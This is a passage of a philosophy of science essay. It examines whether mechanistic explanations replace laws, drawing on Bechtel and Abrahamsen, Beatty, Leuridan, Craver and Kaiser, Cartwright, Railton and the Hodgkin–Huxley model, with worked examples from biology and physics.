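| Glennan (2002) | Replaced by invariant generalisations | Comes from those generalisations | Not required |
| Machamer and colleagues (2000) | Sometimes describe activities; not required | Required: always or for the most part | The role of a part or activity in a mechanism |
| Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) | Usually describe what needs explaining | Not mentioned | Required |

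Bechtel and Abrahamsen illustrate their view of laws with a limit on how much ATP, the molecule in which cells store energy, a cell can make. In the last phase of respiration, the ratio of ATP made to oxygen used is at most 3 to 1. They are willing to call this a law but deny that it explains why the limit exists. The explanation is that the main process for making ATP takes place three times in the series of reactions that ends with oxygen becoming part of water.

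The regularity requirement might mean that a mechanism has to run many times, or only that it would probably produce the same result if the same conditions came about again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a mechanism that has run only once can satisfy the second reading. Even that reading excludes mechanisms that usually fail. The philosopher Beate Krickel proposes reversing the requirement, so that when the phenomenon occurs, the mechanism was typically at work. This would suit Scriven's example of paresis, which only syphilis causes.

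The definitions also differ over whether a mechanism must be *for* something. Machamer and colleagues say that an activity has a function when it contributes to something we already regard as important, as the heart's pumping contributes to getting oxygen round the body. Most mechanists now leave function out of the definition. Hochstein, in *Mechanistic Mayhem*, lists this omission among the differences between the new mechanists and earlier thinkers who modelled mechanisms on machines. There is a mechanism by which the atmosphere traps heat, but an atmosphere that traps less heat has not failed at anything in the way that a stopped watch has failed to do what its maker intended.

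### Do the stages form a sequence?

Machamer and colleagues allow mechanisms to fork, join and form cycles, and regard a single line of stages from set-up to termination as only the simplest case. Operations can also run in parallel, as they do in Bechtel and Abrahamsen's example of the heart. Its two upper chambers pump blood into the two lower ones at the same time, and then both lower chambers pump it out.

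The division into stages is also partly a convenience. In the sodium channel, the repulsion grows as the depolarisation arrives, and the helix turns as the repulsion grows, so there is no moment when one stage stops and the next starts. The order is still not arbitrary, because the repulsion turns the helix and not the reverse. The arrows show what produces what, even when the stages overlap in time.

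Bechtel and Abrahamsen have a more serious worry. They think that defining mechanisms by their set-up and termination conditions encourages a focus on linear processes, when many mechanisms respond continuously to the larger systems they belong to. One of their examples comes from the way cells break down sugar:

phosphoenolpyruvate → pyruvate → acetyl-CoA → Krebs cycle

The enzyme pyruvate kinase carries out the first of these steps. The Krebs cycle, a further series of reactions that releases energy, needs a steady supply of acetyl-CoA. If the cell makes more acetyl-CoA than the cycle can use, the surplus builds up and inhibits pyruvate kinase, so the cell makes less pyruvate and then less acetyl-CoA.

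Suppose the Krebs cycle uses 100 molecules of acetyl-CoA per second and the cell makes 120. The surplus grows by 20 per second and inhibits the enzyme more and more, until production has fallen to 100. If the cycle then starts using 110, the surplus shrinks, the enzyme speeds up and production rises again. (The numbers are invented.)

The sequence of reactions is a good explanation of how the cell makes acetyl-CoA, but it doesn't explain why production keeps pace with use. To explain that, we have to include the feedback from acetyl-CoA to the enzyme, and then there is no obvious first or last stage. The steps are also all going on at once, in different molecules. Similarly, in a cistern, the water lifts the float, and the float controls how fast more water comes in.

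A defender of ordered stages could describe the loop as a sequence in time. First there is too much acetyl-CoA, then the enzyme is less active, then there is less pyruvate, and finally there is less acetyl-CoA. This is accurate, and the mechanists' definitions allow the same part to appear at several stages. However, we can't determine from the list whether the supply will settle down. If the enzyme responds strongly but late, production can keep overshooting in both directions, with the same stages in the same order. To distinguish the two cases, we need to know how strong and how fast each effect is.

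Machamer and colleagues can accommodate this in their account. They count the rates and durations of activities as part of a mechanism's organisation, and they list equilibrium among the possible termination conditions. The objection is therefore to their emphasis, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen concede that scientists often study one operation at a time to keep a problem manageable. Still, the emphasis affects even the description of the sodium channel. Sodium entering through one channel depolarises the membrane nearby, which opens more channels, so the termination of one run is part of the set-up for the next. The description looks linear because it follows one channel as it opens once.

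How well the phrase "ordered stages" fits also depends on what the mechanism does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between producing a phenomenon, underlying it and maintaining it. The phrase fits well when a virus produces symptoms through a series of events that ends with the patient falling ill. It fits less well when a mechanism underlies a capacity such as working memory or maintains a state such as body temperature.

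In other cases, it is hard to find any stages. Hochstein mentions the flow of a fluid, which results from the interactions of its molecules but would stay the same if the molecules swapped places. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a mechanism. If it is, it has parts and interactions, but no part carries out a particular step.

"Ordered stages" is therefore a fair description of how mechanists explain the making of a protein or the opening of a channel, provided that earlier stages produce later ones and that stages may branch or overlap. It is a simplification as a description of mechanisms in general, because the definition that most mechanists now share requires only that the parts' activities and interactions be organised so that they are responsible for the phenomenon. They can be organised in a sequence or in other ways, such as a feedback loop.

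## Do mechanisms work without laws?

Mechanists make three claims against laws: the sciences that study mechanisms have hardly any laws, the laws they do have describe what needs explaining, and activities produce their results without a law governing them. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. For example, biology might have no laws of its own and still depend on the laws of physics, and a law that needs explaining might still explain something else.

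### Does biology have laws?

Beatty (1995) argues in *The Evolutionary Contingency Thesis* that there are no laws of biology. Some generalisations about living things belong to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or follow from these sciences given some initial conditions. All the others describe outcomes of evolution that could have been different. They may be true, but nothing in nature makes them necessary, so Beatty does not count them as laws.

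Under Mendel's first law, when a sexually reproducing organism makes sperm or eggs, half of them carry one member of each pair of its genes, and half carry the other. But genes also affect how an organism makes these cells, and some genes bias the split. Natural selection could therefore make the equal split less common, and in many species some pairs of genes already depart from it. Beatty adds that evolution can reach different outcomes from the same starting point, even under the same selection pressures. Mutations arise at random, and organisms can often adapt to one environment in several ways.

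His argument leaves some role for laws in biological mechanisms. Given the right enzymes and temperatures, chemistry determines how the eight reactions of the Krebs cycle proceed. But evolution could have produced oxygen-using organisms that rely on different reactions, and some organisms do take a shortcut that skips two of the eight. So a biologist who describes these reactions to explain how a cell releases energy may still depend on laws, though not biological ones.

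Beatty also discusses an objection from the philosophers Elliott Sober and Marc Ereshefsky. An organism that splits its genes unequally does not make Mendel's law false if the law was never meant to apply to it. We could state more carefully that organisms split their genes equally when natural selection favours an equal split. Beatty replies that the conditions we add must not be so complete that the conclusion follows by logic alone, since laws are supposed to tell us something about the world. If the conditions describe only the selection pressures, the law will still have exceptions. For instance, Bergmann's rule says that members of a warm-blooded species tend to be larger in cooler climates, because large bodies lose heat more slowly. The rule has many exceptions, which is unsurprising if an animal can also adapt to cold by, say, growing thicker fur.

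Machamer and colleagues argue more briefly that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, though they accept that Ohm's law, which relates current to voltage, describes some of the activities by which nerve cells signal. Their claim about DNA is plausible if a law has to be universal, but a biologist could still establish that a certain protein binds to a certain sequence under certain conditions. Machamer and colleagues themselves say that activities work in the same way under the same conditions, and that we can therefore say what would have happened if things had been different. For example, if one base in a gene had been different, the resulting protein might have bound more tightly to its target. Philosophers usually want laws in order to support claims of this kind.

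### Laws that have exceptions

Mitchell (1997), in *Pragmatic Laws*, accepts most of what Beatty says about biology but denies that it leaves biology without laws. She thinks the laws of physics are contingent too. Fourier's law of heat conduction presupposes that the universe has not reached thermal equilibrium. That condition goes back to the first minutes of the universe and is very unlikely to change, whereas the conditions behind Mendel's equal split are numerous and unstable. Mitchell treats this as a difference of degree. She asks how well a generalisation does what we want laws to do, which is to help us predict, explain and change things, rather than whether it meets a definition of "law".

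In *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, Leuridan (2010) builds on her proposal. He calls a generalisation a *pragmatic law* if it describes a regularity with some stability and some strength. A regularity is more stable if it holds under a wider range of conditions, and stronger if it makes the outcome more probable. A generalisation can be useful without a high degree of either. In the first weeks of the 1854 cholera epidemic, there were 71 deaths per 10,000 houses supplied by a company with polluted water, and 5 per 10,000 supplied by a rival whose water was free of sewage. Fewer than one house in a hundred had a death even with the polluted water, so on Hempel's statistical model the water could not explain any particular death. But the death rate was 14 times higher than with the sewage-free water, which is a good reason to change the water supply.

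A regularity can be stable and strong without being causal, as with the barometer and the storm. To exclude such cases, Leuridan requires causal generalisations to be invariant under intervention, as Glennan did in 2002. He follows the philosopher James Woodward in requiring that an intervention change X in such a way that Y changes, if at all, only because X did. If we drain the tank of a car with a reliable fuel gauge, the needle drops, but if we push the needle down by hand, the amount of fuel stays the same. The amount of fuel therefore explains the reading, but not the other way round. Invariance comes in degrees, but a generalisation that fails under every intervention explains nothing.

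This is a good answer to anyone who infers from the lack of universal laws that generalisations in biology explain nothing, but it is less helpful for defending *laws*. According to Leuridan, Woodward reserves the word "law" for the traditional, demanding kind and argues that laws explain only insofar as they are invariant. If so, a generalisation explains because it is invariant, whether or not it is also a law. Other philosophers include invariance in the definition of a law. Reutlinger (2011) does this in *A Theory of Non-Universal Laws* to escape a dilemma he attributes to Marc Lange, in which a law with exceptions is either false as it stands or trivially true once we exempt the exceptions.

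### Do laws explain, or do they need explaining?

Psychologists tend to call their generalisations "effects". One example is the Garcia effect, our tendency to avoid a food after eating it and then feeling sick. Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that the philosopher Robert Cummins thinks such effects need explaining and don't explain anything themselves. Often psychologists mainly want to explain more basic phenomena, such as how we learn to associate one event with another, and they use the effects to constrain those explanations.

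Bechtel and Abrahamsen take the same view of the 3-to-1 limit on the ratio of ATP made to oxygen used, which they say does not explain the phenomenon "either in general or in any specific case". They also searched the titles of journal articles and found 302 with both "mechanism" and "protein synthesis", but none with both "law" and "protein synthesis". This is good evidence of how biologists describe their work, but an article with "mechanism" in its title can still use plenty of generalisations.

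Bechtel and Abrahamsen are right that the ratio does not explain why it holds. Hempel could agree, since no law explains itself. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's claim about specific cases is less convincing. Suppose a cell uses 100 molecules of oxygen per second to make the maximum of 300 molecules of ATP, and then its oxygen supply halves. The cell can now make at most 150. The ratio explains why its output fell by at least half, but not why the limit is three rather than four.

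Leuridan thinks that critics who dismiss explanations that cite a regularity have changed the question. They start by asking why something happened, then complain that the answer does not say why the regularity holds. In an example he takes from Hempel, slush on a pavement stays liquid during a frost because somebody has sprinkled salt on it. This is a good explanation for a passer-by who did not know about the salt. But the person who sprinkled it might want to know how salt melts snow, and hearing that it always does would not help her. Leuridan concedes that mechanistic explanations are generally better when we have them, and that scientists usually know enough to want one.

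One explanation can also use a generalisation that another explains. Bechtel and Abrahamsen allow that a description of a mechanism's parts may include laws, such as Ohm's law in descriptions of nerve cells. So although a law about what a whole mechanism does cannot replace an account of how the mechanism does it, this is no reason to exclude laws from that account.

### Can something be a cause without a regularity?

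The most radical claim is that activities need no law, not even a weak one. It goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Machamer and colleagues follow her in treating "cause" as a stand-in for more specific verbs. In *Regularities and Causality; Generalizations and Causal Explanations* (2005), Bogen questions what he calls Regularism, the idea that we need regularities to distinguish causes from coincidences. In *Causally productive activities* (2007), he develops Anscombe's alternative, that one thing causes another by engaging in a specific productive activity. If he is right, Hempel's reply to Scriven about the ink stain fails, because we can say that one thing caused another without invoking a law.

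In *Mechanisms and Laws*, Craver and Kaiser (2013) illustrate the view with a world that contains only two billiard balls, which travel towards each other, collide once and fly apart. The balls seem to interact, and this seems to depend only on the two of them, since there are no others. The example shows that a cause need not be part of a pattern that actually repeats. A defender of laws could reply that this world still has a law about how colliding balls behave, and that the law happens to have only one instance. Bogen would need a further argument against this reply.

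Another of their examples, adapted from Jonathan Schaffer, is harder for defenders of regularities. Two nerve cells, A and B, both connect to a third cell, C. When A fires alone, C fires half the time, and the same goes for B. C never fires unless A or B does. On one occasion all three fire. Either A made C fire, or B did, or both did. If A and B act independently, these three possibilities are equally likely, and we can't tell from the regularities which one happened. Craver and Kaiser conclude that there seems to be a further fact about what caused what.

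The example shows only that these regularities do not settle what happened, and finer ones might. If we could watch the molecules that A and B release, we might see that only A's reached C, and we would recognise this as the cause because we know what such molecules generally do to nerve cells. Answering this objection requires assuming that no finer regularities settle the matter, which someone who believes that causes need regularities may not accept. Craver and Kaiser do not insist on Bogen's view, and they point out that other mechanists, including Glennan, tie the interactions in a mechanism to invariant generalisations.

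### A mechanism that usually fails

Bogen's best-known example is the release of neurotransmitters, the molecules that one nerve cell uses to signal to another. The mechanism that releases them fails more often than it succeeds, and Craver and Kaiser say that it works roughly one time in ten. In the passage that Leuridan quotes, Bogen adds that nobody has found any difference in the background conditions to account for the failures. Biologists still describe it as a mechanism, even though it does not meet Machamer and colleagues' requirement that mechanisms work "always or for the most part" in the same way.

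Leuridan replies that the example counts only against strict regularities, since succeeding one time in ten is also a regularity, although a weak one. Craver and Kaiser object that Bogen already had Mitchell's weaker generalisations in mind, and that Leuridan's reply makes the word "regular" almost empty. Even a mechanism that worked one time in a million would count as regular, simply because we could write down the probability.

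Leuridan's reply is stronger than this objection makes it seem, because the mechanisms' success rate also has to be fairly stable. Bogen says that the nervous system copes with so many failures because it has so many of these mechanisms. Suppose, for illustration, that a signal gets through if at least one of 100 mechanisms works, and that each has an independent 10% chance of working. The probability that they all fail is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 3 in 100,000. If each mechanism's chance of working dropped to 1%, they would all fail about 37% of the time. The nervous system can therefore depend on unreliable parts, but only if their success rate is fairly stable.

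However, the calculation explains why the whole system is reliable, not why each part counts as a mechanism. Craver and Kaiser mention a rusty chainsaw that starts arbitrarily rarely. Even if its chance of starting changed from day to day without any pattern, we could still explain how the engine turns the chain when it does start. They think something counts as a mechanism because of how it works on the occasions when it works. In *The Case of Regularity in Mechanistic Causal Explanation*, Andersen (2011) prefers to broaden the requirement of regularity rather than drop it. She distinguishes kinds of regularity so that we can say how regular a mechanism is and at which stages. For example, a mechanism might be unreliable at its first stage but almost always finish once it has started.

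### Do mechanisms depend on regularities?

Leuridan argues that mechanisms cannot replace pragmatic laws because they depend on them. In his view, a mechanism requires regularities in the behavior of both the whole and its parts, but regularities may exist without an underlying mechanism. He adds that a model of a mechanism must include pragmatic laws, but that researchers can establish a pragmatic law without knowing the mechanism.

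To show that the whole mechanism must behave regularly, Leuridan points to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who studied heredity in fruit flies and wanted results that applied to other species. Craver and Kaiser answer that scientists sometimes just want to know how one thing came about, such as how AIDS first reached South Korea. They also note that Leuridan's thesis covers only mechanisms he has defined as stable, so it is true by definition. The disagreement over one-off chains of events is mainly about how to classify them. Leuridan treats them as a different kind of mechanism, while Craver and Kaiser see them as a limiting case of the same kind.

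Leuridan claims that a mechanism cannot behave regularly as a whole if every part behaves completely at random, because such regularity would be very unlikely. Craver and Kaiser reply correctly that "very unlikely" does not mean "impossible". But they admit that parts behaving independently at random would not form a mechanism, so a regularity that such parts produced by luck would not be a counterexample. They then ask why parts that do affect one another could not also produce a regularity by luck. Perhaps they could, but nobody in the exchange gives an actual case.

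Andersen, in *Mechanisms, Laws, and Regularities* (2011), accepts that mechanisms require regularities but denies that mechanisms therefore depend on laws. On her view, laws describe regularities and mechanisms explain them. If a mechanism's parts behave regularly, a smaller mechanism may explain why. For instance, the mechanism by which organisms pass on their genes includes the copying of DNA, which has its own mechanism. She also points out that after biologists discovered the patterns of inheritance that became Mendel's laws, they went on to ask what produced them.

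Her argument about what mechanisms are for is convincing, but it does not remove every regularity from an explanation. At any level, the explanation relies on the parts behaving in certain ways, and a smaller mechanism explains that behaviour only by relying on the behaviour of smaller parts. Leuridan thinks there may be fundamental regularities at the bottom. Craver and Kaiser consider this conceivable, but find it equally conceivable that mechanisms contain smaller mechanisms without end, or that everything rests on single causal relations of the kind Bogen describes.

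### Do models of mechanisms have to state laws?

Craver and Kaiser deny that a model has to contain any general statements. Textbooks often explain a mechanism with a drawing of one representative case. In their view, the drawing explains the phenomenon because it correctly shows what produces it, and how many other cases it applies to is a separate matter that the drawing need not include. They are right about drawings, but if we use a drawing of one fly's chromosomes to explain why flies in general inherit traits in certain proportions, we have to assume that other flies' chromosomes behave the same way, so the explanation needs a generalisation that the drawing leaves out.

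Leuridan uses the randomised trial as an example of how researchers can establish a law without knowing the mechanism. Researchers assign people by chance to receive a drug or a placebo, so that other influences should balance out even if nobody knows what they are. Craver and Kaiser reply that we need some causal knowledge to tell whether the procedure is random in the right way. For example, a survey of homelessness that picks street addresses at random will systematically miss people who have no address. This shows that a trial depends on knowledge of some mechanisms, but not that it depends on knowledge of how the drug works, which is the mechanism Leuridan was talking about.

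Craver and Kaiser have a better argument about when we can apply a generalisation to new cases. If a pattern of inheritance is stable, it will hold outside Morgan's laboratory. Calling it stable gives us no reason to expect this, but knowing the mechanism can. They describe Daniel Steel's method of comparing two species at the stages where their mechanisms are most likely to differ. If the mechanisms match there, we have some reason to expect the same result in both species.

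On the other hand, a focus on mechanisms can hide what different cases have in common, and for some purposes that shared regularity is what matters. Ants, bees and wasps all divide labour within a colony, but Leuridan, following Mitchell, says they do so by different mechanisms. A description of how one species does it would not tell us that the others do it too.

### How much depends on the word "law"?

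The three positions are closer than the titles of the papers suggest:

| | Leuridan | Andersen | Craver and Kaiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does biology have universal laws without exceptions? | Hardly any | Few, if any | Hardly any |
| Can there be a mechanism without regularities? | Only a one-off chain of events, which he treats as a different kind | No | Yes |
| Do mechanistic explanations need laws? | Yes, pragmatic ones | No, but they need regularities | No, although biologists constantly use generalisations |
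| What do they concede? | Mechanistic explanations are usually better than those that only cite a law | Calling a reliable regularity a law may do no harm | There may be fundamental laws with no mechanism behind them |

Much of this dispute is verbal. All of them agree that biologists explain things without biological laws, if a law must hold everywhere and without exception. They also agree that biologists use laws all the time, if a law is any generalisation reliable enough to be useful, a claim Craver and Kaiser call "true but uninteresting". Leuridan says he is willing to give up the word "law". Andersen objects that he begs the question by treating every regularity as a law, and she is right that his conclusion sounds stronger than it is.

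Craver and Kaiser note that "law" can also mean something in nature that produces regularities, rather than a statement that describes them. Machamer and colleagues had laws of this kind in mind when they said that nothing is gained by positing a law behind activities. Leuridan doesn't believe in such laws either, so his argument doesn't count against their claim, even if he is right that every mechanism depends on regularities.

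Even if everybody stopped using the word "law", they could still disagree about whether one thing can cause another without a regularity connecting them. If Bogen is right that it can, we can explain a single event by describing what happened, whether or not it would happen again. To explain a regularity, we still need generalisations about how the parts behave, whether or not we call them laws. A mechanist can accept this without accepting Hempel's model, which also requires what is being explained to follow from those generalisations.

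## Can a mechanistic explanation be rewritten as a deduction?

Cartwright and colleagues think that the regularities mechanists explain usually follow from general principles about the parts, even in the mechanists' favourite examples. They generalise from their treatment of Kepler's law, taking facts about the parts, their features and their arrangement as Hempel's particular facts, and the principles that govern those features as his laws. Such a deduction is also mechanistic because its facts describe the structure behind the regularity.

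The idea goes back to Cartwright's 1999 notion of a *nomological machine*, from the Greek word for law. This is a fairly fixed arrangement of parts with fairly stable capacities, which behaves regularly when run repeatedly in a suitable environment. For example, inserting five quarters into a working vending machine makes a can of Coke drop out. This regularity holds only relative to a certain machine, since the same coins in a parking meter produce no can. But the principles that explain it, about weights, levers and falling objects, also hold for parking meters.

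The thesis covers only regularities, which may have exceptions. Many of the laws that Cartwright and colleagues have in mind are *tendency laws*, which state what one cause contributes to a result, not what happens overall. The law of gravity is an example, since the Earth pulls on a helium balloon even as it rises. To deduce what happens overall from tendency laws, we also need a premise about which other causes are present.

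### The length of the year

Their planetary example is the shape of the orbits, but the length of the year needs less mathematics. Suppose a planet of mass m moves in a circle of radius r around the Sun, which has mass M, and nothing else is near enough to matter. (The Earth's real orbit is very slightly elliptical.) The Sun pulls the planet with a force of GMm/r². By Newton's second law, this force equals the planet's mass times its acceleration, and anything that moves in a circle at speed v accelerates towards the centre at v²/r. So

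GMm/r² = mv²/r

The planet covers the circumference, 2πr, in the time T that one orbit takes, so v = 2πr/T. Substituting this and cancelling m gives

GM/r² = 4π²r/T²

T = 2π√(r³/GM)

For the Earth, r is about 1.496 × 10¹¹ metres, and GM is about 1.327 × 10²⁰ in metres cubed per second squared:

T ≈ 2π√(2.523 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.156 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 365 days

We can also apply the derivation to other cases. The planet's mass cancels out, so a planet twice as heavy as the Earth would have the same year in the same orbit. Mars is on average 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should be 1.524^1.5, or about 1.88, times as long as ours, which correctly gives 687 days.

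Astronomers also run the calculation backwards and deduce the Sun's mass from the length of the year. But the length of the year doesn't explain the Sun's mass, so the flagpole problem arises again. Cartwright and colleagues can accept this because they never claimed that every deduction from laws is an explanation. On their view, the forward derivation differs because its particular facts describe what gives rise to the orbit.

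A mechanist might prefer to follow the planet from moment to moment. In one second the Earth travels about 30 kilometres, and the Sun's pull bends its path about 3 millimetres from a straight line. In the next second the same thing happens in a slightly different direction. This helps us see why the Earth goes round the Sun instead of flying off or falling in. But we get the 3 millimetres from the law of gravity, and without such a figure we could not say whether an orbit takes a year or a week.

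### Nerve cells and cisterns

Cartwright and colleagues maintain that explanations in biology use laws, just as explanations in physics do. Their example is that a nerve cell often releases neurotransmitter at one end shortly after neurotransmitter arrives at the other. The particular facts that help explain this are those in the account of the sodium channel: the resting voltage, the surplus of sodium outside the cell, and the gates that open when the voltage near them passes a threshold. The laws include Coulomb's law, which gives the force between electric charges, and the laws of diffusion. Others are so familiar that we hardly think of them as laws, for instance that particles can get through a wall if it has an open gate, or that a flexible object bends when different forces act on different parts of it.

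The arrangement of the parts determines the order of events, because the gates sit along a long, thin fibre and those nearest the incoming signal open first. It also gives the parts features they do not have separately. Ions distributed unevenly across a membrane produce a voltage, just as a strong branch balanced on a rock becomes a lever, and new laws then apply.

This is much less of a deduction than the one about the year. The law about flexible objects doesn't imply that the protein in the gate will twist to open a pore, since it could just as well twist to keep the pore shut. To deduce that the pore opens, we would need to know the protein's structure and how such structures behave. Cartwright and colleagues admit that this part of the explanation probably won't use the laws of electromagnetism, though they think it should use principles that hold outside nerve cells. Their explanation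 is therefore closer to Hempel's explanation sketch. The sketch is promising because chemists already know a lot about how proteins fold and bend.

The toilet cistern raises a different problem. Pressing the handle pushes down one end of a lever. The other end rises and pulls up a rod, and the rod opens the valve that lets the water out. There is no law that pressing handles opens valves, and pressing most handles does nothing of the kind. But there is a law of the lever: when a lever balances, the force on each side times its distance from the pivot is the same. Suppose you press with a force of 20 newtons, 5 centimetres from the pivot, and the rod hangs 10 centimetres from the pivot on the other side. The lever can then lift the rod with a force of up to 10 newtons, so the valve opens if it needs only 8. (The numbers are invented.)

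Cartwright and colleagues use this example against Bogen, who thinks that what matters in an explanation is a detailed description of what the parts do on a particular occasion. They argue that we can describe one event in several ways, and that only some of these descriptions mention the features that appear in laws. For example, "she pressed the handle" can be redescribed as "a force acted on one arm of a lever", which does mention such features. The argument works well for the cistern, where the lack of a law about handles doesn't prevent a deduction, but it does not show that every activity has a description under which some law applies.

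The cistern also shows one way to handle exceptions. If the bolts holding the lever to the rod work loose, pressing the handle may not flush the toilet. The deduction assumed an arrangement of parts that is no longer in place, so no law has failed. In other cases, the laws themselves may be probabilistic, or may allow a range of outcomes without assigning them probabilities.

### Do people reason about mechanisms by deducing?

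Bechtel and Abrahamsen argue that the deductive model misrepresents how scientists reason. Biologists often skim a paper's abstract and go straight to the diagrams, which can show where the parts are and which operations happen at the same time. But a diagram doesn't move, so the reader has to imagine each part operating. Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that this mental simulation, rather than logical inference, connects a description of the mechanism to the phenomenon.

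Their main evidence comes from experiments with pulleys. In *Mechanical reasoning by mental simulation*, the psychologist Mary Hegarty describes showing people a diagram of a rope running over three pulleys and asking, for example, whether the lowest would turn clockwise when somebody pulled the free end. The lower the pulley, the longer people took to answer. When the question was about the middle pulley, they looked at it, the top pulley and the rope, but not at the pulley below. They seemed to start with the pull on the rope and work through the system one part at a time. Bechtel and Abrahamsen add that people found it considerably harder to reason backwards.

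The parts of a real pulley system all move together, but the people in these experiments divided that motion into successive steps. This is a reason to be cautious about assuming that the stages of an explanation are also stages of the mechanism. The order of the steps was not arbitrary, though, because pulling the rope makes the pulleys turn.

Other experiments suggest that people can reach the right answer by simulation when their explicit knowledge gives them the wrong one. Hegarty describes a task in which people compared a wide glass and a narrow one of the same height, filled to the same level, and judged how far each would have to tilt before the water poured out. They did very badly when they answered from what they knew. When they closed their eyes and tilted an empty or imaginary glass, they were almost always right.

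A short calculation explains the answer. The surface of the water stays level as the glass tilts, so, measured against the glass, it rises on one side and sinks on the other. If the water starts 2 centimetres below the rim, it reaches the rim when the tangent of the angle of tilt equals 2 divided by half the width of the glass. A glass 4 centimetres wide pours at 45 degrees, and one 8 centimetres wide at about 27 degrees. (This assumes enough water to keep the bottom covered.)

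The people with their eyes closed got the right angle without any such argument, which supports Bechtel and Abrahamsen's claim about reasoning. But they probably couldn't have explained why the wide glass pours first. So simulation can lead us to expect the right outcome without explaining it, just as deducing a storm from a barometer reading can.

People also switch between methods. Hegarty reports that people who had to work out how a row of interlocking gears would turn first imagined each gear moving, then noticed that neighbouring gears turn in opposite directions and used that rule from then on. With the rule, they could work out that if the first of five gears turns clockwise, so does the fifth, without picturing the three in between. Munoz Rubke (2025), in *Understanding the link between spatial skills and mechanical reasoning*, likewise concludes that mechanical reasoning combines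 simulation with beliefs and rules of thumb, such as the rule that two pulleys joined by an uncrossed belt turn the same way.

A defender of deduction could respond with Hempel's example of a carpenter who judges the area of a circle by eye. What makes his answer correct is a matter of geometry, whatever psychological process he used to reach it. Similarly, the pulley experiments show how people come to understand a mechanism, but not what has to be true for the mechanism to explain its behaviour. I think this response is mostly right about the experiments, but it means giving up a claim about understanding. Cartwright and colleagues write that we *understand* why a nerve cell behaves as it does because the behaviour must occur if none of the laws is violated. This is probably false as a claim about what goes on in the mind of everyone who understands a nerve cell.

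Bechtel and Abrahamsen also contrast deduction with simulation too sharply. When a mechanism is too complicated to imagine, they say, scientists use equations or computer models to simulate it. A program that simulates the Earth's orbit might calculate the Sun's pull at one moment, use it to work out the Earth's position and velocity a second later, and repeat. Apart from rounding and similar errors, this simulation is a very long deduction, because each step applies Newton's laws to the results of the previous one.

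### Railton's combination of laws and mechanisms

Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, argues that explanations often need both a derivation from laws and an account of the mechanism. His example is the argument that bad weather is coming because the barometer is falling. We can improve this argument by adding that air pressure is falling too, and that bad weather follows whenever pressure falls. The argument then cites a cause, but it still doesn't explain how a fall in pressure makes the weather worse. Railton concludes that the deductive-nomological model is "just incomplete". He thinks the missing account consists of further connections between events, which laws also govern, so he does not see it as an alternative to deduction.

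His main concern is chance. Like Salmon, he thinks we can explain a rare outcome as well as a common one. Imagine a truly random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. On Hempel's statistical model, we can explain why the wheel stopped on red, but not why it stopped at any particular red stop, since each had only a 1% chance.

He considers a nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle, a small cluster of protons and neutrons. On the figures he uses, such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the chance that a given nucleus will decay in a given year is about 1 in 6.5 billion. His explanation of the decay has these parts:

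1. A derivation of the law about uranium-238 from quantum theory. By classical physics, the alpha particle has too little energy to cross the barrier around the nucleus (about 4.2 units, when it needs about 24). Quantum theory gives it a tiny probability of getting through anyway.
2. A deduction that this particular nucleus had that probability of decaying in the period in question.
3. A note in brackets that it did decay.

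The note does not follow from anything before it. Railton accepts this. He says explanations in general are "accounts, not arguments", although the right account of an event that does not involve chance happens to be an argument. So he keeps the laws and most of the deductions in Hempel's account but drops the requirement that an explanation show the event was to be expected.

Railton's treatment of rare events seems better than Hempel's, but it requires the probability to be a real feature of the individual case, not just a frequency that we observe because we have overlooked some difference between cases. If 1% of patients with glandular fever don't develop swollen glands because of some unknown factor they share, Railton would say that no probabilistic law explains their cases. It is therefore uncertain whether his model applies to Bogen's example of neurotransmitter release, since the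 successes and failures may differ in a way nobody has found yet.

### The Hodgkin–Huxley equations

In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published a mathematical model of the action potential, the brief change in voltage that travels along a nerve fibre. In *Physical Law and Mechanistic Explanation in the Hodgkin and Huxley Model* (2008), Craver calls the model "an apparent dream case of covering-law explanation in biology", because we can derive features of the action potential from its physical and chemical laws together with facts about the cell. Yet Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that the model was not an explanation.

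The part of the model that describes the sodium current shows why someone might say this:

sodium current = g × m³h × (V − E)

Here V is the voltage across the membrane, and E is the voltage at which sodium would stop flowing in. Conductance is how easily a current passes, and g is the membrane's maximum conductance for sodium. The variables m and h vary between 0 and 1 as the voltage changes, and m³h is the fraction of the maximum conductance available at a given moment. By Ohm's law, the current equals the conductance times the difference between V and E. Potassium has a similar term. The sum of the currents determines how fast the voltage changes, and solving the equations gives the shape of the action potential.

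We can calculate E from a law called the Nernst equation. For sodium at about 18°C, E is roughly 25 millivolts times the natural logarithm of the concentration outside the cell divided by the concentration inside. In the squid axon this ratio is about 9, so E is about 55 millivolts. Sodium rushing in therefore cannot push the voltage above about +55 millivolts. This is a good explanation of why the voltage peaks at around +50 and not at +100.

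The explanation of m and h is much weaker. Hodgkin and Huxley chose equations for m and h that fit their measurements, without knowing what in the membrane was changing. The model gives the conductance at every moment, but it does not include the channels that open and close. In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver compares the model to Balmer's formula, which gives the wavelengths of light that hydrogen emits but not why it emits them. He thinks the model became part of an explanation only as later researchers discovered the mechanism.

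Craver admits that Hodgkin and Huxley's opinion can't settle the matter, since they might have been wrong about what they had achieved. His better argument is that a model that describes the mechanism lets us answer more questions about what would happen if something changed. With only the equations, we can calculate what happens if the sodium conductance falls to zero, but we don't know what would make it fall. If we know about the channels, we can look for a molecule that blocks them.

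Other philosophers think the model does explain. *What was Hodgkin and Huxley's achievement?* argues that the model leaves out the molecular details on purpose, to show how the behaviour of the whole cell results from many small events. Pence (2017), in *Potential Controversies*, holds that the model describes causes and is in an important sense explanatory, and that Craver and Bogen misread Hodgkin and Huxley's work. Cartwright and colleagues agree with Craver that the equations are not a mechanistic explanation, but count them as a covering-law explanation.

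Much of this disagreement goes away if we ask what the model is supposed to explain. It explains why the voltage peaks where it does, but not why the membrane lets sodium in and then stops. Craver is right about the second question, which is important, but the model still explains something. The example also doesn't undermine the thesis of Cartwright and colleagues that a mechanism usually comes with a derivation that helps to explain the phenomenon. It shows only that we can have a derivation without a mechanism.

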